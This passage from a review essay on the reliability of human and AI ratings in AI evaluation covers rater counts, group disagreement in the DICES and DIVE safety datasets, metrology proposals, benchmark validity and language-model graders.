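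The reverse held when Homan and colleagues counted wins, the items on which A came closer than B to the human average. If A's error on an item is 0.10 and B's is 0.12, A still wins if a new panel changes A's error to 0.11. Extra raters would make the errors steadier without changing many wins, so the money is better spent on more items.

### Why 1,000 ratings may be enough, or far too few

The second paper, *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2026), appears much more optimistic. It found that for every dataset tested, 1,000 ratings or fewer were enough under at least one metric. The ratings were categories such as "toxic" and "not toxic", and the simulations covered totals from 100 to 50,000 ratings, with 1 to 500 raters per item.

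The table gives the smallest total number of ratings that produced a significant result under each of two metrics. Accuracy is the share of items on which the system's most common answer matches the most common human label. Total variation compares the proportions of all the answers, so a system that always answers "toxic" does badly when raters are split 60 to 40. The brackets give the combination of items and raters per item that had the lowest p-value at that total. The number of items is calculated by dividing the total by the number of raters per item.

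| Dataset | Accuracy | Total variation |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity of comments | 2,500 (2,500 × 1) | 1,000 (8 × 120) |
| Safety of chatbot conversations (DICES) | 1,000 (1,000 × 1) | 500 (6 × 80) |
| Offensiveness, raters from 21 countries (D3code) | 2,500 (1,250 × 2) | 1,000 (7 × 140) |
| Tweets about jobs, question 1 | 250 (250 × 1) | 250 (6 × 40) |
| Tweets about jobs, question 3 | 500 (5 × 100) | 250 (1 × 240) |

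A test of eight comments, or even one tweet, is enough in the simulation because B has the same level of noise on every item, so almost any handful of items will show that B is worse. Real systems do well on some kinds of items and badly on others, and a very small test would miss most of that variation. The totals are therefore best read as lower limits. Pandita, Korn and colleagues acknowledge that they could not afford to collect new ratings to check their results.

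The gap between 1,000 and 25,000 is probably due mainly to the size of the difference between the systems. The table's totals assume that B's answers are 30% random noise, a setting of 0.3, while Homan and colleagues' main experiments used settings of 0.05 and 0.1. The two scales are not equivalent, but smaller differences always need more data. As a rule of thumb, detecting a difference one third as large takes nine times as many ratings. Homan and colleagues also worked out how many raters 1,000 items would need, while *Forest vs Tree* reports the combination of items and raters that needs the fewest ratings under the most favourable metric.

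The benefit of extra raters is also hard to judge in both simulations because the systems give K answers per item, just as the human panel does. Moving from 5 raters to 100 therefore means running each system 100 times on every item. Part of the improvement may come from knowing the systems' behaviour better, and running a system again costs much less than hiring another person.

### Raters who judge many items

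Both papers treat each rating as independent. In practice, one person usually rates many items, and a strict rater will be strict on most of them. Adding more items rated by the same person does not cancel out this error.

In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (May 2026), Pandita, Welty and colleagues addressed this by resampling whole raters. When the program draws a person, it takes that person's ratings of every selected item. This is possible with DICES because all 123 raters judged all 350 conversations. With the noise setting at 0.2, switching from resampling raters separately for each item to resampling whole raters raised the total needed under mean absolute error from 1,000 to 2,500 ratings. Under accuracy, the total rose from 25,000 to more than 50,000, the largest they tried. The best number of raters under mean absolute error rose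 from 80 to 100, which was the most they tested, so the true optimum may be higher.

In the toxicity data, the same few people rated each batch of 20 comments. When Pandita, Welty and colleagues kept the batches together, the total number of ratings needed with accuracy as the metric rose from 500 to 2,500, at a noise setting of 0.3. Increases like this may be somewhat too large for real systems, because the simulated systems are made from resampled human raters and reproduce those raters' habits.

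Two months before this correction, Google published practical advice by Korn and Welty in *Building better AI benchmarks* (2026). They write that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few and that researchers often need more than ten. They recommend more items for measuring agreement with the majority and more raters for capturing the range of opinion. They say about 1,000 ratings can give highly reproducible results if the balance between items and raters is right, but they don't mention how large a difference between systems this assumes. Someone comparing two similar chatbots could easily collect too little data by following that figure.

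### More items or more raters?

Research on machine translation suggests the opposite. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) had professional translators mark the errors in translations from English into German and Chinese. The data cover 181 documents and 13 to 15 systems per language, and three people rated each translation. They then simulated many smaller studies by choosing subsets of the ratings, and called a ranking stable if every significant difference in one study went in the same direction in another.

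For the same total number of ratings, one rating per document gave consistently more stable rankings than two ratings on half as many documents. Riley and colleagues therefore recommend a single rater per item. They caution that their raters were experts, that they had at most three ratings per item, and that other tasks may differ. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) mentions a similar theoretical result by Dorner and Hardt, who found that under particular assumptions about binary comparisons, a large enough budget can be better spent labelling more items than relabelling the same ones.

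A short calculation, which is not from any of these papers, helps to explain the disagreement. Riley and colleagues rank systems by their average score. If ratings are independent, the variance of such an average is

V_items / N + V_raters / (N × K),

where V_items is the variance in quality between items and V_raters is the variance between people rating the same item. If the budget B = N × K is fixed, this equals (K × V_items + V_raters) / B, which grows with K. One rating per item is therefore always the best choice for a plain average, however much the raters disagree.

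Mean absolute error is different because noise in the human average shrinks the measured difference between systems. Suppose ratings of an item follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.7, as on WS353. System A predicts the true average exactly, while system B is always half a point too high. Measured against one rating per item, their average errors are 1.356 and 1.415, a difference of 0.058. Measured against the average of 25 ratings, the errors are 0.271 and 0.521, a difference of 0.250. With this metric, collecting more ratings per item can be worth having fewer items.

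The two groups' findings are compatible. *Forest vs Tree* itself favours one or two raters per item for accuracy on four of the five sets of labels in the table. Researchers should choose the metric first, since it largely determines how to divide the budget.

Riley and colleagues also found that rankings were more stable, with the same number of ratings, when one person rated every system's translation of a given document. For German, this roughly doubled the chance of a stable ranking compared with assigning translations at random, because a strict rater then lowers every system's scores.

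However many ratings they collect, researchers can use resampling to learn only about people like their existing raters. Wong and colleagues warned in 2021 that error bars calculated by resampling miss differences between populations entirely. In their example, IRR for contemplation was 0.05 in Mexico City, 0.12 in Budapest and 0.75 in Kuala Lumpur, so resampling ratings from one city would not have predicted the result in another.

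## Disagreement about safety and the reception of the proposal

If people in Kuala Lumpur and Mexico City see different emotions in the same face, the choice of raters partly determines what a benchmark measures. In *Metrology for AI*, Welty, Paritosh and Aroyo suggested testing this by collecting the ratings again from people of one particular nation or background. They did not try it on WS353. Aroyo and other colleagues have since built two datasets that allow such comparisons for ratings of whether an AI system's output is safe.

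### Safety ratings of chatbot conversations

Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, object to giving each conversation a single "safe" or "unsafe" label. Suppose four equally large groups rate a chatbot's reply, and 80% of one group but only 20% of each of the others call it unsafe. Overall, 35% call it unsafe, so the majority label is "safe", and no one could tell from the label that most of one group disagreed. Aroyo and colleagues describe three to five raters per conversation as typical, and with so few, even the individual ratings would rarely reveal the split.

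DICES stands for Diversity in Conversational AI Evaluation for Safety. Its larger part has 990 conversations and 173 raters, 93 of them in India and 80 in the United States, with 60 to 70 ratings per conversation. The smaller part has 350 conversations, all rated by the same 123 Americans. In both parts, people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply, and the raters judged its last message.

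For the smaller part, the team wanted equal numbers of raters from 12 groups, which combined three age ranges with four racial or ethnic categories. They came only fairly close. After they removed 19 raters for poor work, 104 remained, of whom 49 were in the youngest age range and 13 were multiracial, a category not in the original plan.

Latino raters had significantly higher inter-rater reliability (IRR) than the other groups. But when Aroyo and colleagues measured the share of raters who chose the most popular answer, White raters agreed most. The two measures can differ when one answer is much more common than the others, so a group that almost always answers "safe" may still have a low IRR.

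A trust and safety expert also labeled each of the 350 conversations, and five other experts checked the labels. The crowd's majority vote differed from the expert label in 34% of cases. In 30% the expert said "unsafe" and the crowd said "safe", and in 4% the reverse was true. Random mistakes alone would probably not produce such a lopsided split, so the experts were probably applying a stricter standard. A developer who relied on the crowd's majority vote would accept as safe about 105 conversations that the experts judged unsafe.

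Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully separate sincere differences of opinion from careless ratings. Their overall label makes this harder because raters answered 16 questions about each conversation, and a single "yes" made the overall rating "unsafe". A rater who mistakenly answered "yes" to a random 2% of the questions would rate about 28% of harmless conversations unsafe (1 − 0.98¹⁶). The rules for removing bad raters could also remove sincere ones. One sign of poor work was giving every conversation the same label, which a person who sincerely found them all acceptable would also do.

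### Harm in generated images

The second dataset, DIVE (Diverse Intersectional Visual Evaluation), has 1,000 AI-generated pictures, each with its prompt. For *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, including Aroyo, took them from a public challenge to make image generators produce unsafe pictures. Five raters trained in safety policy had already labelled each picture, and the team favoured those with the most evenly split labels. The level of disagreement in DIVE is therefore a poor guide to disagreement about ordinary pictures.

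The team recruited 23 to 25 people online for each of 30 groups, one for each combination of two genders, three age ranges and five ethnicities. After they excluded inattentive raters, 637 people remained. Each rated about 50 pictures on a five-point scale, first for how harmful they personally found the picture and then for how harmful they thought others would find it. Inter-rater reliability was only 0.24.

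If we pick a woman and a man at random, the probability that the woman gave the higher personal harm score is 0.55, where 0.5 would mean no difference. For Black and White raters, it is 0.57. These differences are statistically significant but small, so gender and ethnicity are weak predictors of how a person will rate a picture. The probabilities fall to 0.52 and 0.53 when raters are asked how harmful others would find the picture, so the wording of a question also affects how much groups appear to differ.

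Small differences can still change labels. Rastogi and colleagues simulated ordinary safety tests by drawing five ratings of each picture from one group and five from everyone else, 100 times. They then counted the pictures that were unsafe by the group's average rating but safe by the others' average in at least half of the draws. The count was between 24 and 28 each for South Asian, Latino and Black raters, or about 6% of the 450 pictures chosen to represent bias.

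Rastogi and colleagues also divided each group's IRR by its xRR with everyone else. A result above 1 means that members agree with one another more than with outsiders. The highest figure, about 1.4, was for young Black raters, but this doesn't prove that their views differ from other people's. Suppose a group and everyone else have the same underlying opinions, but the group's IRR is 0.4 and everyone else's is 0.2. Their xRR will be about √(0.4 × 0.2), or 0.28, and the ratio will again be about 1.4, because the outsiders are noisier. Normalised xRR would be 1, so it is the better measure of whether opinions differ. The researchers also attribute the high ratio to a high xRR and a low IRR, when those would make it low.

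Finally, Rastogi and colleagues compared the crowd with the policy-trained raters and two automatic safety filters. They counted a "false negative" when the crowd's most common score marked a picture as harmful but one of the others passed it. False negatives were especially common for bias. The term treats the crowd's answer as correct, a step that Welty, Paritosh and Aroyo had rejected in 2019. A safer reading is that the crowd and the other methods disagree most about bias. Rastogi and colleagues have no demographic data on the policy-trained raters, so they cannot tell whether training or background explains the difference.

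### Imprecision or finding?

Both datasets treat the rater population as a condition of measurement, which fits the metrological view. *Metrology for AI* also warns that researchers who keep rewriting guidelines to raise IRR can hide causes of disagreement that are better left exposed. But Aroyo and colleagues do not present DICES as a continuation of that work. They cite *Truth Is a Lie*, the 2015 attack on single labels, but not *Metrology for AI* (2019).

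DICES and DIVE also depart from Metrology for AI, which in 2019 counted the wide spread of ratings against WS353 as a sign of low precision. In DICES and DIVE, the spread is a finding about people. The difference matters because adding raters reduces imprecision but does not resolve a disagreement between groups. In the toy example, 35% of the panel called the reply unsafe when the dissenting group made up a quarter of the panel. If that group made up half, the figure would be 50%. Adding a thousand raters would make either figure more precise but would not help decide which one to use.

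Metrology can accommodate disagreement about safety. *Metrology for AI* describes an "uncertainty approach", in which the definition of a quantity always leaves out some detail, so a set of true values is consistent with it. The question "How unsafe is this reply?" leaves out much more detail than "What share of American adults would call this reply unsafe?" Researchers could estimate that share for one population after another, with a margin of error for each. Somebody would still have to decide, on grounds other than measurement, whose answer should count for a particular product.

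### Who took up the proposal

The clearest use of the 2019 paper is in the scorecard study by Inel and colleagues. They cite it as one of only a few experiments that had repeated a data collection, adopt its practice of reporting a standard deviation for each item, and reuse its new WS353 ratings. Since Aroyo co-wrote both papers, this is weak evidence of influence on other researchers.

The closest parallel came from Anya Belz of Dublin City University. In *Quantifying Reproducibility in NLP and ML* (2021), she applied the definitions of repeatability and reproducibility from the *International Vocabulary of Metrology*, a standard reference, to language processing. She does not cite *Metrology for AI*, so she probably arrived at the idea separately. Belz wanted to know how closely repeated evaluations of one system agree when the code, the computer or the raters may have changed, whereas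 Welty, Paritosh and Aroyo were asking how good a dataset is as an instrument.

Belz's main measure is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation as a percentage of the average, corrected for small samples. Seven weighings of an ancient neck ring in the British Museum ranged from 87.2 to 92 grams, a coefficient of 2.6%, partly because conservators had cleaned it in 1991. Eight evaluations of one text classifier gave scores from 0.680 to 0.732, a coefficient of 3.8%. For a program that writes football reports, two rounds of human ratings gave coefficients of 13.2% for clarity and 16.4% for fluency, although two measurements allow only a rough estimate.

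None of these papers applies the measure to WS353, but it is easy to calculate. Across the three collections of ratings, the scores of CLEAR+TSA, the best of the four systems, have a coefficient of 13.9% if we treat a correlation of 0 as the bottom of the scale. Its lead over ESA, the worst, has a coefficient of only 2.9%. Three collections are too few for these figures to be exact.

In *Benchmarks as Microscopes*, Saxon, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) called for a new discipline of "model metrology", whose members would specialise in building tests for AI systems, much as specialist firms took over microscope-making from scientists. This proposal, too, seems to have arisen separately. Saxon and colleagues worried mainly that the best models had nearly reached the maximum score on popular benchmarks, and that a company can't tell from general scores whether a chatbot will do a particular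 job. Their example is Air Canada, which had to honour a discount that its chatbot had invented. They would rather check such a chatbot's replies against the airline's written rules, partly because human preferences are expensive to gather and hard to replicate. They would therefore avoid using unreliable raters where possible, whereas Welty, Paritosh and Aroyo proposed in 2019 to measure how unreliable the raters are.

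Later assessments suggest that practice has changed little. Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, writes that AI evaluation "has little in the way of metrology" and sketches a general theory to fill the gap. The theory would combine metrology, psychometrics and the mathematics of when numbers can properly represent a relation such as "at least as capable as".

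*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann et al., 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 166 of them (79%) rely mainly or entirely on the share of outputs that pass or fail, typically reported without a confidence interval. Only 36 distinguish between degrees of harm, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for their scale. More than six years after *Metrology for AI*, safety scores usually still lack the margin of error that Welty, Paritosh and Aroyo asked for.

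Yu and colleagues want scores to reflect real risk as well. They suggest multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by how often people make such requests. For one older model, Claude 3 Haiku, this gives about 7 unrefused requests per 100,000 for hate and toxicity and about 150 for violence and extremism, although the refusal rates, 95% and 81%, look fairly similar. (They print a figure equivalent to 1,150 for violence, which does not follow from their own formula.)

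### Does validity come first?

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* that a precise benchmark is of little use if nobody has defined what it should measure. They were writing about AI evaluation in general, not replying to the 2019 paper, but defining what to measure is the least developed part of that paper.

Wallach and colleagues distinguish four levels. The background concept is everything people might mean by a word such as "demeaning". The systematized concept is an explicit definition that says what to look for. The third and fourth levels are the instrument and the measurements. In their example, a researcher who wants to measure demeaning text first chooses which social groups to consider, then lists observable patterns, such as comparing a group to an animal or a disease, and only then writes instructions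 for raters. They argue that AI researchers often go straight from the background concept to the instrument.

Raters then have to supply the definition themselves. In StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests for stereotypes, crowd workers had to decide whether a true generalisation about a group counts as a stereotype. If they disagree, they may have different values or have answered different questions. Neither IRR nor xRR distinguishes these cases. The same doubt applies to DICES's overall label, since one rater may call a reply unsafe because it takes a political side and another because it could get someone hurt. Researchers can at least check this, because Aroyo and colleagues published the answers to the separate questions. In DIVE, the main question was simply how harmful the rater found the picture.

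Raters can also agree on the wrong thing, such as relatedness instead of similarity in WS353. Such problems are common. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) cites a review of 445 benchmarks for language models, more than half of which used a contested definition or none at all.

The 2019 paper contains a partial reply. Welty, Paritosh and Aroyo proposed measuring validity and wanted every benchmark to come with its guidelines, its principle of measurement and a discussion of its approach to truth. They conceded that most crowd-powered instruments have no stated principle and rely on the intuition that people can do the task. An explicit definition would fit into this documentation. But they did not explain how to test validity, and they did not test it for WS353.

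A better reply is that researchers need precision to find out whether an instrument is valid. One check that Wallach and colleagues recommend is convergent validity, which means that a new measure should give similar results to an established measure of the same concept. Noise limits how similar the results can be, just as it limits xRR. Suppose two measures capture exactly the same concept, and each has a reliability of 0.24, like a single rating in DIVE. Their correlation would be only about 0.24, and someone who ignored reliability might conclude that they measure different things. If each measure used the average of 25 raters, its reliability would be 0.89 by the Spearman-Brown formula, and the correlation would rise to about the same level.

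So researchers designing a benchmark should start with the definition, but they need to know the benchmark's precision to judge how well the definition worked. Wallach and colleagues likewise expect researchers to refine a definition after trying to apply it.

### AI systems as raters

Developers increasingly use language models to grade other models because it is much cheaper than paying people. *SimBench* (2025), a test of how well language models simulate human behaviour, reuses the 990 DICES conversations for this purpose. Rastogi and colleagues tried something similar on DIVE with a small version of Google's Gemma model. They compared its scores with human ratings using Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that is 0 for unrelated rankings and 1 for identical ones. Tau was 0.02 when they gave the model only the instructions and 0.23 when they also told it which demographic group to imitate.

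The second figure is low, but better than it looks, because each of the 30 groups supplied only about one rating per picture, and a single rating has a reliability of 0.24. Even a perfect prediction of the average opinion would have an ordinary correlation of only about 0.49 (√0.24) with such ratings, and tau is usually lower.

Repeatability is easier to test with a model than with people, because a model's first answer doesn't carry over to the next run. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of AI graders on 977 school essays, uses the term "dependability" for how reproducible a score would be, whether or not it is correct, if the same model graded an essay several times. The audit treats severity, a grader's tendency to give low or high scores, as a separate property. Averaging repeated runs reduces random variation but doesn't change severity. The audit also covers instability between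 versions of a model. Under the 2019 framework, any change to the procedure creates a new instrument, so researchers should check an AI grader again after every update.

Using several AI graders does not solve the problem if they share the same tendency. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) compares four AI judges with two clinicians and the study's author on 50 answers to medical questions. The three human raters did not know which system had written each answer or how the AI judges had rated it. Overall, the AI judges were more lenient than the clinicians. But one clinician approved 52% of the answers and the other 70%, so how lenient the AI judges appear depends heavily on which clinician they are compared with.
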